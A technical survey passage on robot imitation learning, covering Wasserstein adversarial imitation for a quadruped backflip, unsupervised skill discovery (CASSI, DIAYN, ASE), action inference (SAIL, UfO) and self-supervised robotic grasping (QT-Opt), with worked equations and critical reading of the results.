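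The team describes the terms as independent of the task, which is only partly true. The last three suit motions that stay in the forward-backward plane, as all four of these do, but would penalise a demonstrated sideways roll. For the real leap and wave, the team also added a reward for keeping the feet in the air longer, which comes close to describing a leap. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' project page, the team adjusted the terms for each robot, task and quality of recording. For the backflip, however, no term rewards turning backwards, so that part of the behaviour came from the recordings.

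### Why the least-squares reward goes flat

A discriminator can easily tell a demonstration from the policy's motion when the robot cannot match the demonstration. Suppose that only rotation speed matters, that the demonstrated flips turn at 6 radians per second, and that an untrained policy manages between 0 and 1. AMP's least-squares loss trains the discriminator to output −1 for everything the policy does. The loss does not favour scoring a rotation of 1 above a rotation of 0, although 1 is closer to a flip. The style reward is zero for any score of −1 or less, so both rotations get zero reward and the policy gets no indication of which way to change.

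The Wasserstein loss has no target values. It trains the discriminator to make the gap between its average score for the demonstrations and its average score for the policy as large as possible. The full loss, which training minimises, is

0.5 · (E_π[D] − E_demo[D]) + 5 · E_demo[‖∇D‖²]

The discriminator could widen the gap indefinitely by scaling up its scores, so the theory limits how steeply D can change. If the slope cannot exceed 1, the best discriminator in the example is a straight line that rises by 1 for each radian per second. A policy that rotates at 1 radian per second then scores 1 more than a policy that doesn't rotate, and one that rotates at 2 radians per second scores 2 more.

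The resulting gap, here between 5 and 6, is the Wasserstein or earth mover's distance, which is the average distance the policy's data would have to move to match the demonstrations. It shrinks steadily as the policy approaches the demonstrations, whereas the Jensen-Shannon divergence that GAIL minimises is the same for any two sets of behaviour that do not overlap. This is the main advantage when the demonstrations are impossible to reproduce exactly, because the policy can still keep improving towards them.

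WASABI enforces the slope limit only approximately, by penalising large weights in the discriminator and steep slopes at the demonstrated points. Li and colleagues plotted both learned rewards for the backflip against rotation speed and height. The least-squares reward was fairly uniform, while the Wasserstein reward was clearly higher along the recorded trajectories than elsewhere.

The drawback is that the scores have no fixed scale, so a regularisation weight that is sensible early in training may later be far too small or too large. WASABI therefore subtracts a running mean μ from the score and divides by a running standard deviation σ:

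r_imitation = (D − μ) / σ

*HumanMimic* (2023), which used a Wasserstein discriminator to train humanoids, describes the same problem. With the original loss, the style reward fell almost to zero, and its large variation made training unstable. *HumanMimic* addressed this by putting a soft limit on the discriminator's output and using e^D as the reward.

### Why the discriminator receives several steps at once

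A policy can also earn reward by repeating one easy fragment of the demonstration, which is mode collapse within a single motion. Suppose the first 20 of a backflip's 60 frames show the robot almost still. If the discriminator compares pairs of successive frames, 19 of the 59 pairs, or 32 per cent, look like standing. A policy that only stands matches those 19 pairs without risking a fall.

For the simulated backflip, WASABI's discriminator received 16 successive observations, which cover 0.32 seconds. Just 5 of the recording's 45 windows of that length (11 per cent) would show only standing. The others include part of the crouch, take-off or rotation, so the discriminator can more easily recognise a policy that never attempts these. The Wasserstein loss should also help, since the reward need not become flat when the discriminator lowers the score of a fragment that the policy produces too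 often. Longer windows also strengthen the discriminator, which is a disadvantage with the least-squares loss.

The evidence for longer windows is mixed. Li and colleagues compared windows of 2, 4 and 8 steps on the stand-up, using demonstrations from a simulated expert. Longer windows tended to speed up learning and slightly improved the final result, but the effect was weaker on the backflip. With the hand-carried demonstrations they found no clear benefit, and a longer window sometimes prevented the policy from learning a motion it had learned with a shorter one. They suggest that the inconsistencies between hand-carried recordings may already counteract mode collapse. A long window may also be more likely to include something the robot cannot do. They varied the window by motion, using 2 steps for the leap, 4 for the wave and the stand-up, and 2 for the backflip on the real robot.

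### The termination penalty

A training episode ends when the robot's base hits the ground. Because the normalised reward averages zero, difficult movements earn negative rewards at first, and a policy can avoid further negative rewards by crashing. Using log D as the reward creates the same bias.

Li and colleagues set the penalty for a crash by working out the worst that continuing could cost. They take −5σ as a practical lower bound on the reward for one step. If every future step earned that much, the discounted total would be a geometric series:

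−5σ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = −5σ / (1 − γ)

With σ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty is −500. A robot that receives −1 per step then gets a total of about −431 if it crashes after 20 steps, compared with −100 if it continues indefinitely. The penalty is also multiplied by the same weight as the imitation reward, which makes it −2,000 for the simulated backflip.

Li and colleagues justify the bound by stating that a reward with zero mean and unit variance stays above −5 with a probability greater than 99.99 per cent. That is true of a normal distribution, but the mean and variance alone guarantee only about 96 per cent. The penalty should still work, since a few extreme steps matter little as long as the discounted average stays above −5. The recordings show no crashes, so the penalty also adds information they lack by strongly discouraging landings on the back.

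### Results in simulation

The carried recordings come without a score, and their timing varies, so a frame-by-frame comparison would penalise a good flip that started slightly late. Li and colleagues instead used Dynamic Time Warping, which stretches or compresses one sequence to find the alignment with the smallest total distance to the other. They compared 20 runs of each policy with each of the 20 recordings and averaged the distances. Lower is better, and only figures for the same motion are comparable:

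| Motion | Least-squares loss | WASABI | Standing still | WASABI on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leap | 155 | 132 | 216 | 154 |
| Wave | 231 | 247 | 460 | 215 |
| Stand-up | 678 | 351 | 494 | Lost its balance |
| Backflip | 814 | 477 | 878 | 504 |

The least-squares version is essentially AMP without a task reward. It did slightly better than WASABI on the wave but failed at the stand-up and the backflip, where the untrained robot is furthest from the demonstration. That fits the explanation about flat rewards. Even the successful backflip was still 54 per cent as far from the demonstration as standing still. Some of that distance may be unavoidable if the recorded motion is impossible for the robot, but the measure doesn't show how much.

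A second experiment used demonstrations with a known score. The team wrote rewards for the stand-up and the backflip, trained experts on them, and gave the imitators 1,000 simulated runs by each expert. On the stand-up, the expert scored 2.24, WASABI 1.54 from base motion alone and the least-squares version 1.07. On the backflip, the scores were 0.77, 0.36 and 0.12. Li and colleagues call WASABI's performance comparable to the experts', but that overstates the backflip result, where WASABI scored less than half as much as the expert. A simulated Solo 8 had performed these demonstrations, so they were physically feasible. The experiment therefore tests learning from partial information, but not from motions the robot can't perform.

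Adding the joint data to the discriminator's inputs did not reliably help. WASABI's score rose to 1.68 on the stand-up but fell to 0.28 on the backflip, and the least-squares version did worse on both. Extra inputs give a discriminator more ways to recognise the policy, and Li and colleagues suspect that this may make the discriminator too strong.

The recordings describe only the robot's base, so the same data can train a different robot. The team added 0.25 metres to the recorded heights and trained a simulated ANYmal to perform the wave and the backflip. Its distances were 193 for the wave and 573 for the backflip.

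### On the real robot

For the hardware trials, the team trained new policies with the stronger regularisation. The leap, the wave and the backflip worked, at distances close to those in simulation, although Li and colleagues give no failure rate. The robot stood up on its hind legs but then lost its balance. An expert policy trained on the hand-written reward failed in the same way, so imitation was probably not the cause. The Solo 8 has no hip joints that move its legs sideways, so it has difficulty correcting a sideways tilt. Li and colleagues also suspect that the simulator modelled the contact between feet and floor inaccurately. Training varied the robot's mass and included pushes, but the supplement does not list friction among the randomised settings.

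The backflip also depended on an external camera system in the laboratory, which tracked ten markers on the robot to measure the position and velocity of its base. The policy needs these measurements because joint angles alone are not enough to tell whether the robot has taken off.

The recordings also did not show what the robot should do after a flip. To get a single flip, the team gave the policy an extra input indicating whether the robot had completed one. After the flip, the imitation reward was constant, and a separate term encouraged the robot to stand still. Otherwise the policy could learn to flip again, since the discriminator had examples of flipping and none of stopping.

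### Later tests of infeasible demonstrations

Li and colleagues tested WASABI on four short motions, too few to show how impossible a demonstration can be before the method fails, and they acknowledge that they did not study this closely. They also searched for the best learning rates, window length and imitation weight for each motion, so the results do not show how well WASABI would do on a fifth motion without such a search. Each policy learned one motion, and no experiment tested whether the same discriminator could cover a large collection of motions.

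Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, directly controlled the infeasibility of the demonstrations. They simulated a point that had to reach a goal without exceeding a speed limit. Half of the demonstrations obeyed the limit, and the other half followed nearly the same path too fast. A policy trained with a version of GAIL that scores pairs of successive states reached the goal in only 15 per cent of trials.

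Their remedy is to train a second network to reconstruct the robot's own movements. It reconstructs familiar movements well, so a large error e on a demonstrated movement suggests that the robot may be unable to perform it. Each demonstrated movement then counts in the discriminator's training with the weight

f = (τ_high − e) / (τ_high − τ_low), limited to between 0 and 1

where the thresholds τ_low and τ_high change during training to admit more of the demonstrations. With these weights, success rose to 90 per cent. The team then recorded people moving a hand-held gripper towards an object and picking it up, deliberately including movements that were too fast or too steeply tilted for a robot. A real Unitree Go2 quadruped with a gripper succeeded in 30 of 40 trials, compared with 6 of 40 for the version without weights.

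This approach selects the feasible demonstrations from a mixture, so it would be less useful for the carried backflip, where every recording may be infeasible. A robot that has never left the ground would also reconstruct a flip badly, so the flip would initially get a low weight. Takebayashi and colleagues did not test a Wasserstein discriminator. They also used a separately trained walking policy to control the Go2's legs.

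*Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality* (Wen, Li and He, 2025) lets the robot imitate demonstrations only as far as its task performance stays close to the best possible. This keeps misleading demonstrations from hurting task performance, but it requires a separate task reward, which WASABI was designed to avoid.

Other projects correct the demonstration before training. *Direct Dynamic Retargeting for Humanoid Imitation Learning from Videos* (2026) converts human movements to satisfy the humanoid's dynamics, then trains policies on them. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) gives people feedback while they demonstrate, so that they can change a movement the robot could not follow.

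Kim, Fahmi and colleagues (2026), in *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation*, started with one bad demonstration and improved it in stages. Their two-wheeled robot had to do a front flip from flat ground, but the original reference, from a hand-tuned controller, showed the robot flipping off a table and colliding with itself. They trained a policy to track this reference within the robot's physical limits, recorded the policy's motion in simulation, and used that recording as the reference for a new policy. The new reference was much closer to feasible because a simulated robot had performed it, and it included every joint angle. Training episodes could therefore start in the middle of a realistic flip, which was impossible with the Solo 8's recordings.

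The second policy succeeded in 93 per cent of simulated episodes, compared with 49 per cent for one trained on the original reference, and it performed front flips on two real robots. When the simulated robot had to flip onto a 70-centimetre box, policies trained on the original reference never succeeded, while those trained on the once-refined reference succeeded in 91.9 per cent of attempts. Kim and colleagues regard adversarial imitation as unstable and sensitive to its settings, but they did not compare it with their method. Their method relies on an operator to judge each simulated flip and decide whether to run another round.

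## Skills extracted from unlabelled motion data, including some nobody demonstrated

The backflip project trained a separate policy for each motion. To train one policy to perform several motions, engineers usually label every recording and use the label as a command. *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions* (Li, Blaes and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that needs no labels, called CASSI (Cooperative Adversarial Self-supervised Skill Imitation). The researchers used it to train one policy for the Solo 8 quadruped on a mixture of six motions, and the policy learned to perform each of them on command. When the number of commands differed from six, the policy also learned motions that were not in the recordings.

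### How a code comes to control a behaviour

CASSI gives the policy an extra input z, the latent skill. With six skills, z has six possible values. The training program draws one at random at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the end. At first the policy behaves much the same under every value, so training has to link each one to a different behaviour.

The reward that creates this link comes from DIAYN, a method for learning skills without demonstrations or a task reward, which Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Diversity is All You Need*. DIAYN maximises the mutual information between the skill Z and the states S that the policy reaches:

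I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about which skill is active without seeing the robot's state, and H(Z | S) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. With six equally likely skills, H(Z) is log 6, or about 1.79 using the natural logarithm. If each skill leads to its own set of states, H(Z | S) is zero and the mutual information reaches its maximum of log 6. The mutual information is zero if all six skills lead to the same states.

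The true probability of each skill given a state is too hard to calculate, so a classifier q, the skill discriminator, estimates it. An imperfect estimate can only lower the result, so training maximises a lower bound on the mutual information. In CASSI, the classifier receives a short sequence o of observed features, and the reward is

r_skill = log q(z | o) − log p(z)

where p(z) is 1/6 for six skills. The reward is 0 if the classifier gives the active skill a probability of 1/6, which is no better than chance. It is 1.10 at a probability of 1/2 and reaches its maximum of 1.79 at certainty. The classifier needs no human labels because the training program drew z itself and therefore has the right answer on record.

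Eysenbach and colleagues keep the term −log p(z), although it is the same for every skill, because log q alone is never positive and would favour ending episodes early, like the reward log D in adversarial imitation. They also keep p(z) uniform throughout training. An earlier method that learned p(z) soon sampled only a handful of skills, so the others were no longer trained.

DIAYN also rewards each skill for acting as randomly as possible. If a skill acts randomly near the states another skill visits, it will often stray into them and become hard to identify, so this reward pushes the skills apart. In simulation, a two-legged runner learned to run forwards and backwards, to flip and to fall over. A four-legged body learned to walk along many curved paths but never in a straight line.

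This objective doesn't require the skills to be useful. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a slight difference in states can make two skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully different. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2022) add in *ASE* that such methods often fail to find useful behaviours for bodies with many joints and are unlikely to find natural-looking ones. CASSI narrows the search by requiring every skill to resemble the recordings.

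### Two discriminators with opposite roles

Resemblance is the job of a second network, the imitation discriminator, which uses AMP's loss and reward and is the policy's opponent. With the skill discriminator, the policy cooperates: it earns more when the network identifies the active skill correctly. The total reward is

r = w_task · r_task + w_imit · r_imit + w_skill · r_skill + r_bonus + r_reg

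where r_reg stands for penalties that keep the motor commands steady. In the experiments on extracting skills, the task weight was 0, the imitation weight 1 and the skill weight 0.5.

These weights strongly reward the policy for using all six codes. Suppose the recordings contain six motions, including trotting, in equal amounts, and the policy trots perfectly whatever the code. Trotting is then six times as common in its behaviour as in the data. The formula for AMP's ideal discriminator gives a score of −0.71, which corresponds to an imitation reward of 0.27. The skill reward is 0 because the codes cannot be distinguished from the motion. A policy that performs a different motion for each code receives 0.75 for imitation and 0.5 × 1.79 ≈ 0.90 for skill, a total of 1.65.

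In theory, the imitation reward alone should also discourage the policy from only trotting, since a leap it never performs would earn the full 1. But a trotting robot can't learn to leap through small changes that each look like a recording. Motions between a trot and a leap may resemble neither, which is probably why training settles on one motion. Even a policy that performed all six motions could earn the full 0.75 while ignoring the code, for example by choosing a motion at random.

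The skill reward has a weakness early in training. When the policy tries something new, the skill discriminator has no experience of it and can't identify the skill, so the reward is low. Familiar behaviour pays better, and the policy stops exploring. Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*, addressed this problem with a bonus called DISDAIN, which CASSI also uses. It trains several skill discriminators and rewards their disagreement:

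r_bonus = H[average of the predictions] − average of H[each prediction]

Suppose one of two discriminators assigns probability 1 to skill 1 and the other assigns probability 1 to skill 2. Each prediction has an entropy of 0, but their average is an even split with an entropy of 0.69, so the bonus is the difference, 0.69. If both predict an even split, the bonus is 0. Both predictions then indicate that the two skills look alike, and more visits to that state would not change them. The bonus therefore rewards visits to states where the discriminators lack data, but not to states where the skills really overlap.

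The bonus disappears as the discriminators gather data. *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) points out that if some skills reach a new region first, they use up the bonus there and leave none for the others. Li and colleagues do not report running CASSI without the bonus, so its contribution to their results is unknown.

### Sorting six motions without labels

The six motions were a crawl, a walk, a trot, a leap, a wave and a stilt gait. Expert policies from the backflip project performed them in simulation, on robots with varied mechanical properties. Li and colleagues recorded 1,000 trajectories of 120 time steps for each motion, cut them into clips of 8 steps and removed the labels. The short clips reproduce one difficulty of real recordings, that an animal may change its behaviour at any moment. The data were otherwise unusually clean, because every motion was feasible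 for the robot and all six were equally common.

An obvious alternative is to sort the recordings first and then train on each group separately. The comparison used spectral clustering, which groups recordings according to their nearest neighbours. The table gives the proportion of clips that each method assigned to the wrong motion:

| Method | Length of clip (steps) | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CASSI's skill discriminator | 8 | 0.016 |
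| Spectral clustering | 8 | 70.2 |
| Spectral clustering | 20 | 29.1 |
| Spectral clustering | 40 | 21.1 |
| Spectral clustering | 60 | 17.9 |
| Spectral clustering | 120 | 0.08 |

Clustering barely worked on 8-step clips, where its error was 70.2 per cent, compared with the 83 per cent expected from random guessing among six equally common motions. That error also seems to depend on the sample, since clustering a random tenth of the same clips gave 43.6 per cent. On complete trajectories, clustering was almost perfect. Sorting first may therefore be good enough when each recording contains a single motion from start to finish, and CASSI's advantage may lie in data where recordings contain several.

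The researchers trained a separate classifier on the true labels to identify which motion the trained policy performed under each code. With CASSI, each of the six codes produced a different one of the six motions. When the skill reward's weight was zero, which leaves essentially AMP, the policy performed the same motion under every code. Measuring realism alone would not reveal this mode collapse across skills. The collapsed policy can score well on fidelity, which is high when the classifier confidently recognises each skill as one of the six motions. Its diversity score is low, because diversity is high only when different codes produce different motions.

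AMP does not always collapse. The A1 quadruped kept several gaits because the commanded speed varied and different gaits suited different speeds. This experiment had no task reward, so nothing rewarded the policy for switching.

Li and colleagues then ran the policy on a real Solo 8 without further training. They recorded ten trajectories of 120 steps for each skill and applied the same classifier. When they changed the code during a run, the robot switched from one motion to another, including on a course with obstacles. They describe the replications as faithful, but they present the hardware results only as plots and pictures and don't report how often the robot fell.

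### Motions outside the recordings

An engineer with unlabelled data usually doesn't know how many motions it contains, so the number of codes is a guess. Li and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong guess on a policy that also had to follow a commanded forward speed, using the same reward formula as for the ANYmal. With six codes, each code corresponded to one motion. With more or fewer, some codes produced motions that the classifier labelled as a mixture, such as partly one gait and partly another.

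They explain this by treating the six recorded motions as the corners of a shape. The imitation reward keeps the policy inside the shape, and the skill reward pushes each skill away from the average of all the skills. With six codes, each corner gets one. With more, the extra codes have to settle inside the shape, as blends of the recorded motions. With fewer, the codes have more freedom, and some settle at corners and others between them.

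A surplus code may earn more reward by producing a blend than by duplicating another code's gait. If two codes both produce a trot, the skill discriminator can give each a probability of at most 1/2, which lowers each code's skill reward by log 2, or 0.69. At a weight of 0.5, that is a loss of about 0.35 per step. A blend that the discriminator can identify with certainty therefore earns more reward overall if it loses less than 0.35 in imitation reward and follows the speed command equally well. The recordings contain no blends and no reward term specifically rewards blending, so the incentive comes only from the number of codes.

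Li and colleagues call these skills "novel" and "useful" within the scope of the defined task. Novel here means that the classifier did not clearly assign the motion to one of the six classes. But the classifier can only divide its prediction among those six, so it might also give a mixed label to a clumsy movement that resembled none of them, or to a robot that alternated between two gaits. Useful means that the skill earned a high reward for following the commanded speed. Training had rewarded every skill for this, so a high score shows that a blend did not prevent the robot from doing its task, but not that the blend was better at anything. For example, no experiment tested whether a mixture of crawling and trotting could pass under an obstacle too low for a trot at a speed too high for a crawl.

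### The choice of features decides what counts as a skill

The engineer selects the features that CASSI's skill discriminator receives, and two motions count as different only if those features differ. If the features describe only the robot's trunk movement, two gaits that carry the trunk forward in the same way count as one skill. Adding the joint angles lets the discriminator distinguish the gaits, so the policy can earn reward for keeping them apart. Li and colleagues state that the choice of features depends on the user's interest.

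An experiment with DIAYN shows how much this choice can affect learning. A simulated four-legged robot had to visit five waypoints in order and received a reward only on reaching each one. Eysenbach and colleagues gave the skill discriminator only the position of the robot's centre of mass, so two skills counted as different only if they moved the robot to different places. A controller choosing among these skills navigated better than one choosing among skills learned from the full state. The method still needed no labels, but the researchers had used knowledge of the task to choose the features.

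### Skill embeddings and how to select a skill

A list of six codes suits a small repertoire. For ASE, Peng and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with a sword and shield on more than a hundred motion clips, and replaced the list with a continuous range of codes, called a skill embedding. Each code is a point on the surface of a sphere, and nearby points should produce similar behaviour. Designers don't have to guess the number of skills, and motions that fall between two skills are a normal part of the range. The sphere also prevents a controller from choosing a code far from any that the policy has practised, which could happen in an unbounded space.

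The reward combines GAIL's original formula with a skill term:

r = −log(1 − D(s, s')) + β log q(z | s, s')

where β sets the weight of the skill term. Here q estimates a direction on the sphere, and the skill term rises as the estimate comes closer to the true code.

The researchers found that this reward could still produce a policy that used the code only at the start of an episode. If the code changed later, the policy might ignore the change and continue with its first behaviour. They therefore changed the code several times within each training episode and added a penalty:

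(KL(π(· | s, z₁), π(· | s, z₂)) / d(z₁, z₂) − 1)²

KL measures how much the policy's actions differ under two codes in the same state, and d measures the distance between the codes, from 0 for identical codes to 1 for opposite ones. The penalty is zero when the two quantities are equal, so distant codes have to produce different actions. CASSI kept each code fixed for a whole episode, but the Solo 8 still responded when the code changed. The problem may be milder with only six well-separated motions.

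The humanoid learned to get up after a fall and continue, although none of the clips showed this. The skill came from the 10 per cent of training episodes that started with the humanoid in a random fallen position, which the researchers created by dropping it from the air.

With a continuous code, a user can't tell which point on the sphere produces a kick. ASE uses reinforcement learning to train a second policy that chooses codes for each new task. *CALM* (Tessler, Kasten and colleagues, 2023) trains an encoder together with the policy. The encoder turns a motion clip supplied by the user into a code, from which the policy produces a behaviour with the same main characteristics. In the paper's example, a simulated character walks to a target in a crouch, kicks it and raises its arms in celebration. Both projects used animated characters, which avoid the difficulties of a real robot's motors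 and sensors.

Labels would make it easier to select a skill, but they do not prevent collapse by themselves. In *Integrating Controllable Motion Skills from Demonstrations*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2024) gave labelled motions to a GAIL-style method for legged robots. They report that the discriminator still tended to ignore the labels, especially as the number of motions grew, and that the resulting controllers performed only a few motions, which the user could not control. They therefore trained the discriminator to reject genuine recordings paired with the wrong label, so that a policy that trots when commanded to jump receives little reward, however realistic its trot.

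### Dog gaits selected by speed

In *Walk like Dogs*, Kang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) obtained several gaits from unlabelled recordings without a discriminator. They used 13,076 poses of a dog and a mirror image of each. They first adapted the motions to a Unitree Go2 quadruped. One program calculated joint angles that kept the standing feet in place and the knees above the ground, and another adjusted the result so that the robot's motors could produce it.

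Next they trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a short code and reconstructs the data from it. The code was a point on a sphere in 18 dimensions, and the network reconstructed each pose from the code and the previous pose. A policy then learned to choose a code at each step so that the generated motion matched the commanded forward and turning speeds. A second policy made the robot follow this motion by adding small corrections to its joint angles.

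As the commanded speed fell from 1.8 to 1.2 and then to 0.7 metres per second, the simulated robot changed from a gallop to a trot and then to a pace. Its typical speed error was 0.11 metres per second. The real Go2 switched from a pace to a trot when the commanded speed rose from 0.6 to 1.0 metres per second. Nobody had specified the number of gaits or when to switch between them.

In this system, the user sets the speed and the gait follows from it, whereas CASSI lets the user choose the two separately, at least for motions that can reach the commanded speed. Kang and colleagues criticise AMP for unstable training and mode collapse, but they did not train it on their data for comparison. Their own method preserved the variety of the data by reconstructing it, but could not make up for a lack of recordings. Where there were few, as for fast galloping and the transition between pacing and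 trotting, the motion generator may fail to follow the command and continue its previous gait.

### Inferring the actions that a recording leaves out

Motion data can lack actions as well as skill labels. AMP and CASSI do not need the actions because they compare only motions. *Self-Supervised Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2023) describes SAIL, a different combination of self-supervised and adversarial learning that reconstructs the actions so that behaviour cloning becomes possible.

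The robot can learn about actions from its own behaviour, because it has a record of every command it gave. SAIL repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts, at random in the first round, and stores each state, its action and the next state.
2. An inverse dynamics model learns from these records to predict which action leads from one state to the next.
3. The model assigns a probable action to every step of the demonstrations.
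4. The policy learns these inferred actions by behaviour cloning.
5. The policy acts, and some of its new records join the training data for the inverse model.

The loop can reinforce its own errors. If the inverse model stops predicting an action, the policy stops using it, and the new records contain fewer examples from which the model could relearn it. According to Monteiro and colleagues, policies from earlier methods of this kind sometimes do nothing until the agent stops. One such method, IUPE, keeps only the records of runs that reached the goal, but a person must then write a test for each task to check whether the goal was reached.

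SAIL replaces that test with a discriminator that receives whole sequences of states. SAIL adds a run to the data only if the discriminator cannot distinguish it from the demonstrations. The discriminator also corrects the policy directly, because another network predicts the next state from the current state and the policy's action, and training can backpropagate from the discriminator's output through this prediction to the policy's parameters. In GAIL, the policy has to learn by trial and error which actions raise the discriminator's score.

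The tests used four small simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), driving a car out of a valley (MountainCar), swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). The table gives average returns. GAIfO is a version of GAIL that compares pairs of successive states. Only behaviour cloning and GAIL received the demonstrator's true actions.

| Method | CartPole | MountainCar | Acrobot | LunarLander |
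|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 22 | −200 | −499 | −170 |
| Behaviour cloning | 219 | −102 | −80 | 63 |
| GAIL | 302 | −200 | −274 | 120 |
| GAIfO | 500 | −200 | −128 | 200 |
| IUPE | 500 | −167 | −76 | −81 |
| SAIL | 500 | −99 | −79 | 184 |
| Demonstrator | 500 | −98 | −75 | 257 |

Doing nothing should hurt most in MountainCar, where the car has to drive up the opposite slope to gain momentum and one of its three actions is neutral. SAIL nearly matched the demonstrator there, while GAIL and GAIfO did no better than random actions. But a return of −200 means only that the car never reached the flag, so a car that drives back and forth without success gets the same score as one that stays still. Monteiro and colleagues' evidence that the discriminator prevents halting is informal. They noticed stopped or nearly stopped agents with most of the other methods and none with SAIL, but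 did not count them.

They also warn that an agent can earn a high return without imitating the demonstrator well, so they report the discriminator's accuracy as a second check. It was about 50 per cent on all four tasks, no better than chance. But on LunarLander the accuracy was 49 per cent even though the policy scored well below the demonstrator. They kept the discriminator small so that it would not memorise the few demonstrations, and it evidently failed to detect differences that affected the landing.

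Gavenski, Leonetti and Rodrigues (2026) dropped the inferred labels in *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment*. Their objection is that several actions can lead to the same next state, and a label commits the policy to one of them. Their method, UfO, trains the policy π and a model G of the next state in alternation. The policy minimises

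|s' − G(s, π(s))|

over the demonstrations, where s' is the state that the demonstrator reached next. Any action that leads there, according to the model, is acceptable. The model itself learns only from the agent's own experience.

Gavenski and colleagues then add a discriminator for 10 rounds of training with small updates. They keep this stage short because longer adversarial training can make the policy copy the demonstrator's movements where they don't suit the situation, or forget what it has learned. They also freeze G, which could otherwise learn to predict states that fool the discriminator but no longer match the simulator.

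On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the demonstrator's average return was 9,512 over 10,000 new starting positions. The policy reached 9,820 before the adversarial stage and 9,960 after it, so the discriminator added only 1.4 per cent. UfO matched or exceeded the demonstrator on all five simulated bodies in the study, but it needed plenty of data. On HalfCheetah it took 300 demonstrations to overtake the demonstrator, and with 10 it fell short, unlike two of the competing methods. The study did not compare UfO with SAIL, and neither method has results on a physical robot in these papers. A policy that outscores its demonstrator no longer imitates it exactly, which Gavenski and colleagues accept because they aim for a better policy rather than the closest possible copy.

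## Robot arms that label their own grasps

SAIL could infer the actions missing from a recording because the agent had a record of its own commands. A robot arm can also record the outcomes of its actions. If it grips and lifts an object, a sensor can detect the object, and the attempt becomes a labelled training example without anyone watching. This avoids much of the cost of teleoperation, where only a fraction of the recorded data is useful for training, according to Potter.

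Three projects developed the idea. In *Supersizing Self-supervision*, Pinto and Gupta (2015) had a single robot practise grasping for 700 hours. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) used up to 14 arms and let them correct their movements as they reached for the object. In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) applied reinforcement learning to the whole grasp attempt.

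| Project | Robots | Attempts | Test for a successful grasp | Success on unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto and Gupta | One two-armed Baxter | 50,000 | Force at the gripper after lifting | 66% |
| Levine and colleagues | 6 to 14 arms | 800,000 | Gap between the fingers, or a change in the bin after dropping the object | 80% |
| Kalashnikov and colleagues | 7 KUKA arms | 608,000 | A change in the bin after dropping the object | 96% |

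The projects used different objects and grippers, so their success rates are only roughly comparable. For a closer comparison, Kalashnikov and colleagues ran the 2016 method on their own test, where it succeeded in 78 per cent of attempts.

### Predicting the outcome of a grasp

Earlier grasping networks often learned from images on which people had marked good places to grasp. Pinto and Gupta objected that most objects can be grasped in many ways, so an unmarked place is not necessarily a bad one. People also tend to mark the handle of a cup even if the robot could hold the cup elsewhere. Their Baxter robot instead chose a random point on a cluttered table and a random gripper angle, closed its gripper and raised it 20 centimetres. These attempts succeeded 8 per cent of the time.

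The network received an image patch centred on the grasp point and estimated the probability of success at each of 18 gripper angles, from 0 to 170 degrees in steps of 10. Each attempt tested a single angle, so training adjusted only the output for that angle. After about 40,000 random attempts, the robot began to favour grasps that the network rated highly, and 38 per cent of these succeeded. Pinto and Gupta added the results to the training data, much as in DAgger, but a sensor supplied the labels instead of an expert. They report that 2,000 such attempts improved the network more than 20,000 random ones did, and attribute this to grasps that the network had wrongly rated as likely to succeed.

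The system still depended on human labels indirectly. Part of the network came from an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people had labelled. Without this pretraining, the network's accuracy at predicting the outcome of grasps on new objects fell from 76.9 to 64.6 per cent.

Baxter chose a grasp from one image and carried it out without taking another. Levine and colleagues trained a network g(I, v) to estimate the probability that moving the gripper by v and then closing it would succeed, given the current image I. To choose a movement, the system sampled 64 candidates and concentrated the next sample around the best six, for three rounds of sampling in all. It repeated this search two to five times a second, so the arm could adjust if an object rolled away or the gripper missed its target. A version trained on the same data that chose its grasp from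 a single image failed in 43 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent for the version that continuously corrected its movement.

An attempt of ten steps supplied ten training examples, each combining the image at that step, the remaining movement to the gripper's final position, and the outcome of the attempt. This reduced learning to ordinary supervised prediction, but it assumed that moving from A to B and then to C has the same result as moving directly from A to C. The assumption fails if the gripper pushes something on the way. Levine and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested that reinforcement learning might let a robot deliberately reposition objects before grasping them.

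### QT-Opt's training loop

Kalashnikov and colleagues trained a Q-function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. The state consisted of a camera image, the gripper's height and whether the gripper was open. An action could move or turn the gripper, open or close it, or end the attempt. The robot received a reward of 1 at the end of a successful attempt and 0 at the end of a failed one. Each earlier step carried a penalty of 0.05 to encourage speed. Attempts lasted at most 20 steps.

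The system repeats five operations:

1. **Act.** The arm carries out an action and the camera records the result. To explore, the arm takes a random action one time in five.
2. **Detect the outcome.** After the attempt, the arm moves out of view and the camera photographs the bin. The arm then drops whatever it is holding back into the bin, and the camera takes a second photograph. If the two images differ by more than a threshold, the program records a success.
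3. **Store it.** Each state, action, reward and next state goes into a database that all seven robots share, along with data from earlier experiments.
4. **Update the value estimate.** Training moves Q(s, a) towards r + 0.9 · V(s'), where r is the reward for the step and V(s') is the estimated value of the best action in the next state.
5. **Choose the next action.** A search like the one in the 2016 system looks for the action with the highest Q. The robots load an updated network every ten minutes.

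Taking the best of many estimates tends to select one that is too high. QT-Opt therefore calculates V(s') with two older copies of the network and uses the lower value. On the real robots, this raised the success rate from 63 to 81 per cent with the rest of the system unchanged.

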